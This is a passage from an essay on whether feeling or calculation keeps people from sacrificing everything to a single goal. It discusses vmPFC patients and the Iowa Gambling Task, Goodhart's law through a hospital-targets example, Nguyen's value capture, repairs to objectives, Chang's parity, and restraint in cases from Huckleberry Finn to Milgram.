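Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the order of the cards makes the bad decks look good at first. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, and the loss of $1,250 comes only on the ninth. Players learn to prefer the bad decks and then have to change their minds. Fellows and Farah had earlier found that vmPFC patients were slow to do this in a simple game with two decks, and kept choosing the one that used to win after it had started to lose.

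So they reordered the cards to put losses near the start, while keeping the long-run results the same. They tested about ten patients with vmPFC damage and about ten with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area higher and further to the side that is important for holding information in mind. Both groups did worse than healthy people on the original task. On the reordered task, the vmPFC patients did about as well as healthy people, but the dorsolateral patients still did badly.

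This result is the strongest evidence against the usual interpretation of the task. If vmPFC patients had lost the signals that warn people about bad decks, they should have struggled whatever the order of the cards. With so few patients, the study could have missed a small remaining problem, but their improvement still needs explaining. The same objection applies to the reversed task, where the bad decks also looked better at first because their immediate losses were smaller.

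### Twenty years of further studies

The task is now a common clinical test, and researchers have given it to people with many kinds of brain injury. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 studies of 994 people with brain injuries and 1,194 without. The two groups did equally well on the first 20 cards, but then the injured group fell behind. Over the whole task, the gap was a moderate 0.57 standard deviations.

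But the smaller studies tended to report larger gaps, which would happen if researchers were less likely to publish small studies that found no gap. After correcting for this, Moore and colleagues estimated a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. The range of uncertainty ran from 0.59 in the expected direction to 0.20 in the opposite direction, so the result is compatible with no difference.

Most of the injuries were strokes or blows to the head, and Moore and colleagues had too little information to compare different parts of the brain. Only two of their 39 samples were made up specifically of people with vmPFC damage. Both samples give Damasio some support. In Wang and colleagues' study, 27 vmPFC patients took about 49 of their 100 cards from the good decks, compared with about 51 for dorsolateral patients and 56 for healthy people, and only the vmPFC group did significantly worse than the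 healthy group. However, Moore and colleagues list the healthy people's average age as 21 and the patients' as nearly 50. In Xi and colleagues' study, 16 vmPFC patients took about nine of their last 20 cards from the good decks, and healthy people took about 12.

Other studies suggest otherwise. Sarah MacPherson and colleagues, like Fellows and Farah, found that patients with frontal damage did worse wherever in the frontal lobes the damage was. Jérémy Besnard and colleagues (2017) found no significant difference between 15 patients with prefrontal damage and 30 healthy people. The patients chose from the good decks slightly more often than the healthy people did, on about 68 cards against 63.

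The task is therefore a weak basis for claims about what the vmPFC does, let alone about emotion. It also may not be a good measure of how people manage outside the laboratory. Moore and colleagues note that few studies have examined this in people with brain injuries, and that scores are not very stable on retesting. Elliot's bankruptcy and divorces show that something was wrong with his decisions, regardless of how he performed on the task.

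### Feeling, comparing or unlearning?

Schneider and Koenigs (2017) survey the findings from people with vmPFC damage and several explanations that researchers have proposed for what goes wrong.

On Damasio's account, these patients have lost the emotional signal that marks an option as good or bad. This explains why Elliot could list options without preferring one, and why some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. It also fits reports that damage to the amygdala or to areas that sense the body can impair performance on the gambling task. But many of those reports came from the Iowa group, whose samples were small and sometimes included the same patients.

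These patients still have emotions. Elliot had a quiet sense of humour and rare, brief flashes of anger. Other patients have more trouble with anger. Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007) had vmPFC patients play a game in which one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the offer is refused, both get nothing. The patients refused unfair offers more often than healthy people did. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, so it seems unlikely that the patients felt too little. If they have an emotional problem, it is that their feelings do not reliably match what matters, or do not last long enough to guide a decision.

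Fellows and Farah's work suggests that these patients have lost the ability to unlearn. This explains the gambling results better than Damasio's account does, because it predicts that reordering the cards will help. It may also explain why Elliot did not learn from his disasters. But it doesn't explain the patient with the appointment book, who had no old preference for either date to give up and still could not choose between them. It also doesn't rule out a role for emotion, because a player who has grown fond of deck B has to stop liking it, and this could be as much an emotional change as an intellectual one.

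A third possibility is that the vmPFC enables people to compare the values of different things. *Damaged Self, Damaged Control* (2010) belongs to a line of research that studies the separate processes involved in decisions. In 2007 Fellows and Farah asked people which they preferred in each of many pairs of foods, colours or famous people. There was nothing to learn or unlearn, and no money at stake. The vmPFC patients were more likely than others to contradict themselves, for example by preferring a first item to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. They had no such trouble when judging how things looked.

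Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) offered people different combinations of chocolate bars and cartons of juice. Patients with vmPFC damage more often than people without it made sets of choices that no single ranking of the combinations could explain, which means that no utility function in expected utility theory fits them. A calculative model can show people how to act on their preferences, but it assumes that those preferences are consistent, and these patients seem to have partly lost that consistency.

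This account covers more of the evidence than the other two. It fits the inconsistent preferences and the appointment book, and it can explain why Elliot had trouble choosing among options he fully understood. It does less to explain why reordering the cards helps, so the vmPFC may contribute to both comparing and unlearning. Comparing could also involve emotion, because people may compare a salary with an evening at home by how each makes them feel. But nothing in these experiments shows that the comparison has to be felt, so someone could accept all the results and say that the patients' ability to calculate is damaged.

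### Are these patients narrow optimisers?

There is fairly good evidence that injuries to the brain systems that register and compare value cause people to make worse choices. This is much weaker evidence that those systems keep people from sacrificing everything to one goal, because people can choose badly without doing that.

Elliot sometimes looked like a narrow optimiser in small tasks. When he spent an afternoon deciding how to sort documents, Damasio observes, he was doing one step of the task too well and losing sight of its purpose. Damasio suggests that feelings help people keep their larger goals in mind, as a pilot's sense of responsibility for his passengers does while he attends to the details of landing. But Elliot didn't stick to small goals either. He would drop a task for something he found more interesting, and he moved from one business venture to the next.

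The patients in the gambling task seem to respond to immediate results rather than pursue a single measure. They preferred the bad decks when those paid the most per card, and still preferred them in the reversed version, where the bad decks had the smaller immediate losses. By contrast, someone who gives her whole life to a job at a bank gives up her evenings for years in the hope of a promotion. She can plan ahead, ignore distractions and learn from her mistakes, none of which Elliot could do reliably.

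Research on moral dilemmas comes closer to the question of restraint, since patients with vmPFC damage are more willing than others to endorse harming one person to save several. A direct test would take people who can pursue one goal effectively, weaken their emotions while leaving their ability to plan intact, and measure whether they sacrificed more for that goal.

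## Why does pursuing one measure damage other values, and can calculation correct it?

Elliot and patients like him chose badly without being single-minded. Capable people with undamaged brains are more likely to sacrifice everything else to one goal, especially when someone is measuring their progress towards it.

Suppose Joan manages a hospital and has 100 staff hours a day to divide between speed and care. Hours spent on speed (w) shorten the queue. Hours spent on care (c) go into examining patients properly and explaining what is wrong with them. Suppose also that the hospital's true value to its patients is the square root of w × c, so hours spent on one are worth nothing if none are spent on the other.

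| Hours on speed | Hours on care | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The health ministry can measure waiting times but not care, so it tells Joan to cut waiting times. If she starts with 20 hours on speed, this is a good instruction. As she moves hours from care to speed, waits get shorter and the true value rises from 40 to 50, so anyone looking at the figures would conclude that short waits are a sign of a good hospital. Beyond the even split, waits keep getting shorter while the true value falls. It falls slowly at first, so she may not notice. Going from 50 to 60 hours lowers the true value by one point, but going from 90 to 100 lowers it by thirty.

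### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes the idea more exact by treating optimisation as considering only options that score above some level on the proxy, and raising that level. In the best case, the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. In the "strong" case, it falls towards its minimum, as it does in Joan's hospital once she passes 50 hours. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a "weak" case in between, where the proxy stops carrying information about the goal and further effort is wasted.

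Which case applies depends partly on whether extreme scores come from extreme merit or extreme error. Suppose Joan hires doctors by how many patients they see in an hour. If a few doctors are exceptionally good, they will have the highest scores, and she should hire them. But if a few are exceptionally careless, they will have most of the highest scores, and raising the score she requires will get her worse doctors.

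Pursuing a proxy can therefore do good, and a real target much like Joan's may be an example. In 2002, the UK government told emergency departments to admit or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, the target at first covered 90 per cent of patients, and by 2005 it covered 98 per cent. Critics said it led to cheating. One study found that departments were referring patients who needed procedures such as complex suturing to other specialties, so trainees were missing the chance to practise those skills.

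Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, point out that waiting times are among the few things in health care that one can measure directly. There are no usable data on the clinical quality of much of health care. When a hospital reports that it has met its targets, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well. In *What's measured is what matters*, they describe governing by targets as taking a part to stand for a whole.

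But Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and reduced deaths by 14 per cent. Doctors also admitted more patients, which could have explained the fall in deaths. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the researchers think it did not, because deaths fell more where waits fell more and had no relationship with admissions. However, a systematic review cited in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* suggests that the target did not consistently improve clinical outcomes.

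If Gruber and colleagues are right, English emergency departments were near the top of Joan's table in 2002, spending too few hours on speed. Speed and care also compete less in a real department than in the example, because treating a bleeding patient quickly is part of caring for them. A target can therefore improve a hospital for years, but its manager cannot tell from waiting times alone when to stop pushing for speed.

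### When people come to want the score

Joan might pursue the target reluctantly, knowing that patients need more than a short wait. She might also come to think of a good day as one with short waits. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Value Capture* (2024), calls this second change value capture. It happens when three conditions hold:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
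2. Something in the agent's surroundings, often an institution, offers an explicit version of those values, which is usually simpler and often a number.
3. The agent adopts this version unchanged, and it comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

Nguyen's first example is a relative who went on a European holiday with two old friends. She was looking forward to operas and long dinners, but her friends were wearing Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. In his view, they followed the step count because it was clearer than anything else they cared about, and no device measured either of the others.

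A better documented example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools after the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank them. Before the ranking, some schools had concentrated on research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities nearby. Applicants had to read about the schools, visit them and think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. The ranking depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants, and most of these schools abandoned their missions.

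Nguyen distinguishes the schools from the students. A dean who chases the ranking may only be responding to incentives, with her own values unchanged. Some students were doing the same, since employers look at rankings too. But Espeland and Sauder found that most applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself. Perhaps many had not yet worked out what they wanted and used the ranking instead of deciding for themselves.

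People can use a measure without being captured by it if they keep judging it against what they really want. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after years at a laptop can aim for a daily step count, because "feel less stiff" is hard to act on in a busy week. After a few months, she can ask whether she feels better, and keep, change or drop the target. Similarly, an applicant who wants to work on immigration reform may need the influence that comes with a highly ranked school. She can take the ranking into account and still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism better.

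Nguyen also describes a less obvious form, which he calls application capture. An academic may sincerely say throughout his career that he values truth and understanding, but judge each article he writes by its citations. Joan could likewise sincerely say that care matters as much as speed, but judge every week by the queue. Knowing what is valuable is therefore not enough for restraint, because people also have to use that knowledge when they judge how things are going.

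### Why a borrowed value fits badly

Nguyen objects to value capture because people adopt values without adjusting them. He does not object to the values coming from outside, since people get most of their values from parents, friends and teachers. He draws on Millgram's idea that people learn from experience which goals suit them. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale, and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs he could do with control, and came home happy.

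An institution can't adjust its measures in this way, because it needs everyone to count the same thing. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide was smaller on fertile land than on poor land, so only someone who knew the area could say how big it was. A distant official can administer acres much more easily, but one acre may feed a family well and another hardly at all.

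Nguyen's own misery and enjoyment were his evidence that a value fitted badly or well, which supports a causal role for feeling in finding out what is worth pursuing. But he extends the argument to groups, and says their adjustments are unlikely to depend so heavily on inner feeling. A hospital could notice that its target fits badly if patients keep coming back with the same complaint. It needs evidence about how things are going and a willingness to change the target, but the evidence need not be a feeling.

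### What *The Score* adds

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores make games enjoyable and work dreary. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, an account of the book, describes what he calls striving play, in which people temporarily adopt the desire to win because they enjoy the struggle. A player who dislikes the scoring can abandon the game, but an employee who ignores her targets loses her job. Nguyen advises the employee to keep an ironic distance from her targets. For example, a broadcaster may need subscribers to reach people, and can pursue them for that reason while remaining willing to give some up.

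In Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), Nguyen says he had meant the book to be about the past twenty years of algorithms, but came to see them as the latest stage of a 400-year spread of bureaucracy. He calls the difference between what matters and what bureaucracies can easily track "the gap". His own screen time once rose sharply because he was reading two translations of Kant on his iPad, which could count the minutes but could not distinguish Kant from rubbish.

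Nguyen thinks measures can do good as well as harm. In a story he admits he learned from *The Wire*, New York's police began to count arrests and closed cases, and the numbers exposed corruption and bias. Then officers found that they could close a higher proportion of cases by discouraging people from reporting crimes. As with Joan's table, the same measure led first to a gain and then to a loss.

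Some reviewers think Nguyen still gives measures too little credit. Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026) reports David Runciman's complaint that scores often break the codes by which "self-serving professors, bishops and dukes" used to run things. Runciman says university rankings "are corrupting because they are useful". In Reactor's *Gaming, Metrics, and The Value of Ignoring Recipes* (2026), Ruthanna Emrys, who used to develop measures for the American government, similarly finds Nguyen a bit dismissive of how much power people get from standardisation. This seems fair, because if nobody counted waiting times, Joan's hospital might run for the convenience of its senior doctors, and patients would have no figures to support their complaints.

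### Was the calculating at fault?

A defender of the calculative model can say that Joan calculated correctly but had the wrong objective. If the ministry had asked her to maximise the square root of w × c, she would have worked out that w × (100 − w) is largest when w is 50, and divided the hours evenly without needing any feeling for her patients. On this view, people who sacrifice everything to one measure need a better objective rather than less calculation.

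This is correct about the example, but it understates calculation's part in the damage. A lazy manager with the same wrong target might have stopped at 60 hours and lost one point, whereas Joan lost all fifty because she was thorough. The more effectively someone pursues a mistaken objective, the more damage she does, so anyone who might have the wrong objective has a reason to hold back. Someone who relies on calculation could accept this too, if she had some idea of how her objective might be wrong.

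People who pursue one measure often don't know what else they will damage. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells a case from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began planting timber trees at exact intervals and clearing away the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for the next century. But without leaf litter and a variety of plants, the soil deteriorated, and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. Later foresters had to add fertiliser and bring back birds and insects artificially.

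Two different mistakes led to this. The first was a bad forecast of what the plan would do to the soil. The objective was good enough as far as timber went, since someone who cared only about timber would have rejected the plan if he had known its effects. The damage took generations to appear, and stronger feelings about trees would not have revealed it sooner. The second mistake was to leave out of the objective the fruit, nuts, game and resin that the forest had also supplied. Anyone who had gathered these would have noticed their loss straight away, but a better forecast of timber would not have included it. The foresters would have had to change the objective to count these other goods.

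### Repairing the objective

Suppose the ministry realises its mistake and finds a way to measure care. It could add the two measures, giving Joan six points for each hour on speed and four for each hour on care. Every hour she moves from care to speed gains her two points, so she moves all of them, and the true value is zero again. Weights of 51 and 49 would have the same result. If the weights were equal, every division of the hours would score the same and the measure would be no help.

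Clare's table of job offers was also a weighted sum, but it did no such damage because she was comparing a few fixed offers, each with some pay, some interest and some time with her family. Joan can move her hours one at a time, and a weighted sum gives her no reason to stop.

The ministry could instead allow for diminishing returns, so that the first hours on anything count for more than later ones. For example, it could add the square root of the hours on speed to the square root of the hours on care. An even split then scores about 14.1 and putting everything into speed scores 10, so Joan divides the hours evenly. Mistakes about the weights also do much less harm. If speed still has a weight of six against four for care, she puts about 69 hours into speed, and the true value is 46 instead of zero.

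This is a many-objective utility function, the calculative model's standard way of representing someone who cares about several things, but its exact form still matters. Suppose Joan could have either 100 hours that she must spend on speed or 40 hours that she can divide evenly. The repaired measure scores the first option at 10 and the second at 8.9, so she would choose the first, even though its true value is 0 and the second's is 20.

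The ministry could also set a constraint, telling Joan to make waits as short as she can while spending at least 30 hours on care. She then puts 70 hours into speed, and the true value is about 46. A floor like this is attractive when nobody can agree on how much an hour of care is worth compared with an hour of speed, because the ministry does not have to decide that. But it does have to choose the floor. With a floor of 10 hours the true value is 30, and with a floor of 80 it is 40. Joan will also treat the floor as the right amount of care and spend no more hours on it than she has to.

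Joan could also stop trying to do as well as possible. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing the first option that is good enough. If Joan gradually moves hours into speed and waits become tolerable at 60 hours, the true value is 49. But if waits don't become tolerable until 95 hours, the true value is only about 22, and people tend to raise their standards, as the UK government did between 2002 and 2005. Satisficing also doesn't rule out extremes. If the first plan Joan considers puts all 100 hours into speed, she will accept it because waits will be short enough.

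These repairs all partly work in the example, but only because someone noticed that care matters. Suppose Joan spends ten of the hours she now counts as care teaching junior doctors. The 30-hour floor protects only what the ministry defines as care. If that definition leaves out teaching, Joan will shift those ten hours to speed before she gives up anything else, and a few years later the hospital will find that nobody can do complex suturing.

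Someone may also notice a value and still fail to include it in the calculation. Nguyen (2024), in *The Limits of Data*, gives the example of a cost-benefit analysis of a new overpass. Figures for how much faster people will get to work are easy to find, but many of the costs are hard to quantify, and the analysis depends on the figures that are easy to gather. An analyst can reasonably reply that a rough guess is better than leaving a cost out, since leaving it out amounts to guessing zero, but she can only guess at the costs she has thought of.

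A procedure, like the worksheet Clare could have filled in, can prompt people to notice what they have missed. The hospital could ask departing patients what went wrong, or the ministry could require an outside inspector to list what each new target might harm.

### Formulas against experts

Formulas can go wrong in many ways, but a good deal of research suggests that for many predictions Joan would be mistaken to trust an experienced doctor's judgement instead. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as which prisoners would break their parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

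William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions made by formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. They did substantially better than the experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest there was little difference. The formulas were still more accurate when the experts were experienced, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, where one might expect human understanding to help.

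The formulas don't need carefully chosen weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes described an admissions committee for a graduate programme in psychology. The committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with their teachers' ratings some years later, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A formula that gave equal weight to the applicants' grades, test scores and the quality of their previous university reached 0.48. A formula that imitated the committee's own weighting reached 0.25, beating the committee because it applied that weighting the same way every time.

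This shows that people are often bad at combining information, but not that they can do without judgement. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to look at and at knowing whether more of each thing is better or worse, and that a formula cannot do this for them. For example, someone had to choose grades and test scores before a formula could combine them.

The predictions in these studies could also be checked against a later result, but Clare has no such check on the weights in her table.

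Even a formula that predicts well may not be a good target. Dawes reports that subtracting how often couples argued from how often they made love separated happy from unhappy couples quite well. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. A couple who agreed never to argue would improve their score, but they might only have stopped telling each other what was wrong.

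### Values without a common scale

All the repairs so far, except the floor and satisficing, require Joan to put speed and care on one scale. Some philosophers think that certain values have no common scale, so no utility function could represent them properly.

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), defends an argument from small improvements. Suppose someone leaves Joan's hospital £100,000, and the board can spend it on a garden for dying patients or on training nurses from poor families. After a long discussion, the board thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. A local firm then offers to add a £500 pond to the garden. The garden is better with the pond, but the board still does not think it better than training the nurses, so the two original options were not equal. Chang concludes that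 such options can be comparable without one being better or the two being equal, and calls them "on a par".

One calculative answer is that one option is better, or the two are equal, but the board doesn't know which, and its estimate is too rough for a pond to make a difference. This is plausible for gardens and nurses, whose effects are hard to predict, but less so when someone knows the options well. A man who has just tasted a coffee and a tea may find neither better, even if the coffee is then slightly improved. It seems odd to insist that he is missing some fact about which he prefers.

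A more accommodating answer replaces the single utility function with a range of them. The board may be unable to say exactly how much dignity in dying matters compared with opportunity for nurses, but it can rule out some weights as absurd. One option is then better than another only if it scores higher on every remaining weighting. The garden scores higher on some weightings and the nurses on others, and the pond changes very little. This produces the pattern Chang describes, and it fits the view of many decision theorists that rational people may have incomplete preferences.

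It can also help Joan reject the narrow plan without knowing exactly how the two values compare. Suppose she knows only that speed deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, so that the true value is w^a × c^(1−a), with a between 0.4 and 0.6. The best number of hours to spend on speed is then somewhere from 40 to 60, depending on a. But 60 hours beats 90 at both extremes, by about 47 to 24 when a is 0.4 and 51 to 37 when a is 0.6. To choose between 40 and 60 hours, she could toss a coin, follow last year's timetable or go with whatever appeals to her.

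Elizabeth Anderson makes a stronger objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), arguing that goods differ in how people should value them, not only in how much. It is appropriate to use a scalpel, respect a patient and love a friend, and she holds that each of these ways of valuing involves its own attitudes, including emotions. Suppose a rich man offers the hospital £2 million to move him to the top of the transplant list. On Anderson's view, a board member who asks whether £2 million is enough is already making a mistake, because she is treating other patients' fair claims as something the hospital could sell.

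A defender of calculation can add a constraint that the hospital never sells a place, however high the offer. He can also point out that the board cannot avoid trade-offs, because turning down £2 million means employing fewer nurses, and some patients may die as a result. If the board still refuses, and its choices are consistent, he can find numbers that represent them. But, as in the representation theorems, those numbers would only summarise choices the board had made without using them.

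Anderson could accept that the constraint leads to the right decision and still say that a board which only follows the rule does not value its patients as it should. The rule is enough if good choice requires only that nobody buys a place on the list, and the board can follow it without feeling anything. But if good choice also requires respect for the people waiting, and respect is partly a feeling, then a better formula cannot make the board respect them.

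## How could feeling and imagination stop the pursuit of a single goal?

Joan's hospital got worse because she kept moving hours from care to speed. Feeling something for the patients might have stopped her, but it isn't obvious how.

### Emotion as an interruption

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs meant to simulate human thinking had no emotions and only one motive at a time, whereas nearly everything people do serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing, thought this described the programs fairly. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he asks how a mind that can attend to only a few things at a time looks after many needs.

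Simon describes a plan as a set of instructions nested inside larger ones. A man walking to the 1400 block steps with his left foot, then his right, until he reaches the end of a block, then crosses the road and starts again. Every step serves the overall plan. If nothing could interrupt that plan, he would keep walking even with a lorry coming towards him. Simon therefore adds a process that monitors for anything urgent while the plan runs and sets the plan aside when needed. Danger, hunger or an anxious memory can trigger this interruption, which Simon identifies with emotion. He says little about how emotion feels, and assumes that the feeling comes afterwards, from the body's arousal.

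This explains how Joan can drop her spreadsheet when a patient collapses outside her office. It does less to explain how she would notice that care has been getting worse for two years, because the events most likely to interrupt people are sudden and intense. Simon observes that an event usually interrupts people less as it recurs. An experienced cyclist, for example, can hold a conversation that a beginner would keep breaking off to watch the road. In the same way, Joan's fortieth letter of complaint will probably disturb her less than the first. Simon also expects a hungrier rat to be harder to interrupt. If people are similar, emotion will interrupt them least when they are most absorbed in a single goal.

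Simon argues that a system can avoid single-mindedness without emotion, by taking its goals in turn or by building several requirements into one goal. In his example, a gentleman who wants dinner also wants his beef cooked and legally bought, and wants to eat it in his dinner jacket. Simon sees no need to pick out one of these as the real goal. He blames the programs' single-mindedness largely on oversimplified standards for a good choice. A defender of calculation would explain Joan's mistake the same way. In Simon's theory, emotion deals with needs that are too urgent to be taken in turn.

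To stop the pursuit of a single goal, an interruption also has to serve some other goal. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), working in the same tradition, trace emotions to interruptions and conflicts among several goals. On that view, Joan's unease about the wards would show that she still wants something besides a short queue. If value capture had gone so far that she wanted nothing else, only a threat to that goal would interrupt her.

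### Making excuses harder

People who notice the damage they are doing can still explain it away. Kauppinen thinks feeling helps to prevent this. In his example, someone knows that it is wrong to cut off water and electricity from a million enemy civilians, but is tempted to look for a loophole or exaggerate the military advantage. Kauppinen argues that if this person grasped the wrong through a feeling, it would hold their attention and be harder to treat as minor. He therefore calls this kind of grasp a "rationalization-stopper".

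Joan might tell herself that care will recover once waiting times fall, or that the patients who complain would complain anywhere. If she then spent an hour with a man whose appendix burst because nobody had time to examine him properly, she would probably find her excuses harder to believe. This is plausible, but Kauppinen does not support it with an experiment, and he claims only that feeling makes excuses harder.

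His example also suggests a weakness in relying on feeling. He admits that people struggle to grasp a wrong done to a million people, especially if they are angry with the victims. If so, feeling does least to stop people from excusing an act when it harms a great many, which is when restraint matters most. Feeling can also come too late. Valjean's guilt changed his life, but he felt it only after he had taken the boy's coin.

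A rule can also block excuses. If the ministry required 30 hours of care a day and sent someone to check, Joan would find it harder to make excuses to herself. She could still ask the ministry to suspend the rule until the winter was over, but officials who had met the man with the burst appendix might be harder to persuade.

### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

Unlike the person in Kauppinen's example, who already knows that his plan is wrong, the hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* fails to carry out a plan he thinks is right. Huck is helping Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience torments him for wronging Jim's owner, who never harmed him. He decides to turn Jim in, and immediately feels happy. But as he paddles away, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting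 for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell them the truth and can't. He says the man is white, and despises himself for being weak.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck has arguments for turning Jim in, based on what he owes Jim's owner, but none for protecting him. It never occurs to him that nobody can own a person. Sympathy leads him to protect Jim anyway. If Twain's psychology is right, a feeling can hold someone back without first changing his mind about what he ought to do. James Montmarquet argues that Huck deserves no praise for this because he did not believe he should help Jim, but *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that argument.

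Heinrich Himmler, who as head of the SS ran the Nazi concentration camps, was much closer than Huck to being a narrow optimiser. He told a group of SS generals that if ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only about whether the ditch was finished. Yet Bennett thinks Himmler had sympathies, and that his morality overrode them. Himmler praised his men for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows" who had neither become heartless nor broken down. He himself carried on despite nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor put down to inner conflict.

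If Bennett is right, sympathy is not enough to restrain people. But the evidence that Himmler felt sympathy comes mainly from his own speeches and his doctor's recollections, and a man can feel sick at mass murder without caring about the victims. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), the philosopher Hannah Arendt suggests that Himmler taught the killers to turn their pity on themselves by thinking about how heavy their duty was rather than what they were doing to people. Their distress would then have helped them carry on, because they could admire themselves for bearing it.

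Bennett also discusses Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who seems to have felt no conflict. Edwards believed that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rejoice when they see it. He thought the saints would feel no pity because they would know that God felt none. Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life.

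Bennett advises letting principles and sympathies correct each other. Wilfred Owen's experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into almost a pacifist. In one of his poems, a man too slow to put on his gas mask chokes to death, and Owen ends by calling it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting. But principles should sometimes override sympathy, as when a mother lets a doctor examine her screaming child. Principles also help people through periods when they are angry or depressed and feel little for anyone else. Huck doesn't see that he could revise his principles. He decides instead to give up morality and do whatever is handiest, which works only because he is kind.

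### What stops people, and what lets them carry on

Jonathan Glover's *Humanity* (1999), a study of twentieth-century atrocities, describes how sympathy for people who are suffering and respect for their dignity hold people back from cruelty. In apartheid South Africa, he writes, a policeman with a club chased a black woman at a demonstration in Durban in 1985. When her shoe came off, good manners seem to have stopped him before pity did. He had grown up believing that a man should pick up a woman's shoe, so he did, and their eyes met as he handed it back. After that he could not hit her, and he left.

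Glover also describes many cases where these responses failed. People can weaken the responses by humiliating victims until they no longer seem to deserve respect, or by keeping victims at a distance, as bomber crews do. Historical cases can show how restraint works, but not how often, because massacres that people could not bring themselves to order leave few records.

Arendt gives imagination a larger role. She reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. She thought that ambition drove him more than hatred did, and that he could not think from anyone else's standpoint. For example, he complained at length to the policeman interrogating him, a Jew from Germany, that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel. He seemed to expect sympathy and not to realise how the complaint would sound to the policeman.

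Arendt's idea of thinking from someone's standpoint does not require sharing his feelings, so her account supports a need for imagination more than a need for emotion. Eichmann said that he was too upset to watch when he visited a killing site at Chełmno, but his distress did not stop him from going back to arranging the trains.

Later research has weakened Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the philosopher Bettina Stangneth draws on interviews he gave in Argentina before his capture, in which he boasted about his work and regretted not having killed more people. If he was partly acting when he appeared as a dull official at his trial, lack of imagination explains less than Arendt thought. A fanatic may also be good at imagining other people's standpoints, and use this to keep his victims calm while they are being deported.

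### Bringing the victim closer

If sympathy restrains people, more of them should stop when they can see the person they are hurting. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested this at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Participants acted as "teachers" in what they thought was a study of learning. An experimenter told them to give a "learner" an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was working for Milgram, and the shocks weren't real.

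In four versions of the experiment, Milgram brought the learner closer each time. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists how many of the 40 people in each version went all the way to 450 volts.

| Position of the learner | Number who went to 450 volts | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 | 65 |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 | 62.5 |
| Same room, close behind the teacher | 16 | 40 |
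| Same room, teacher holds his hand on the shock plate | 12 | 30 |

People obeyed about as often whether or not they could hear the learner cry out, but they obeyed less often when he was in the room with them. Each group was small, so Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 people, and found that people were less likely to obey when the learner was closer, after allowing for 13 other features of the experiments. In a less familiar version, the learner was a friend or relative of the participant, and only 3 of 20 participants went to the end. In another, the participant only read out the words while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 went to the end.

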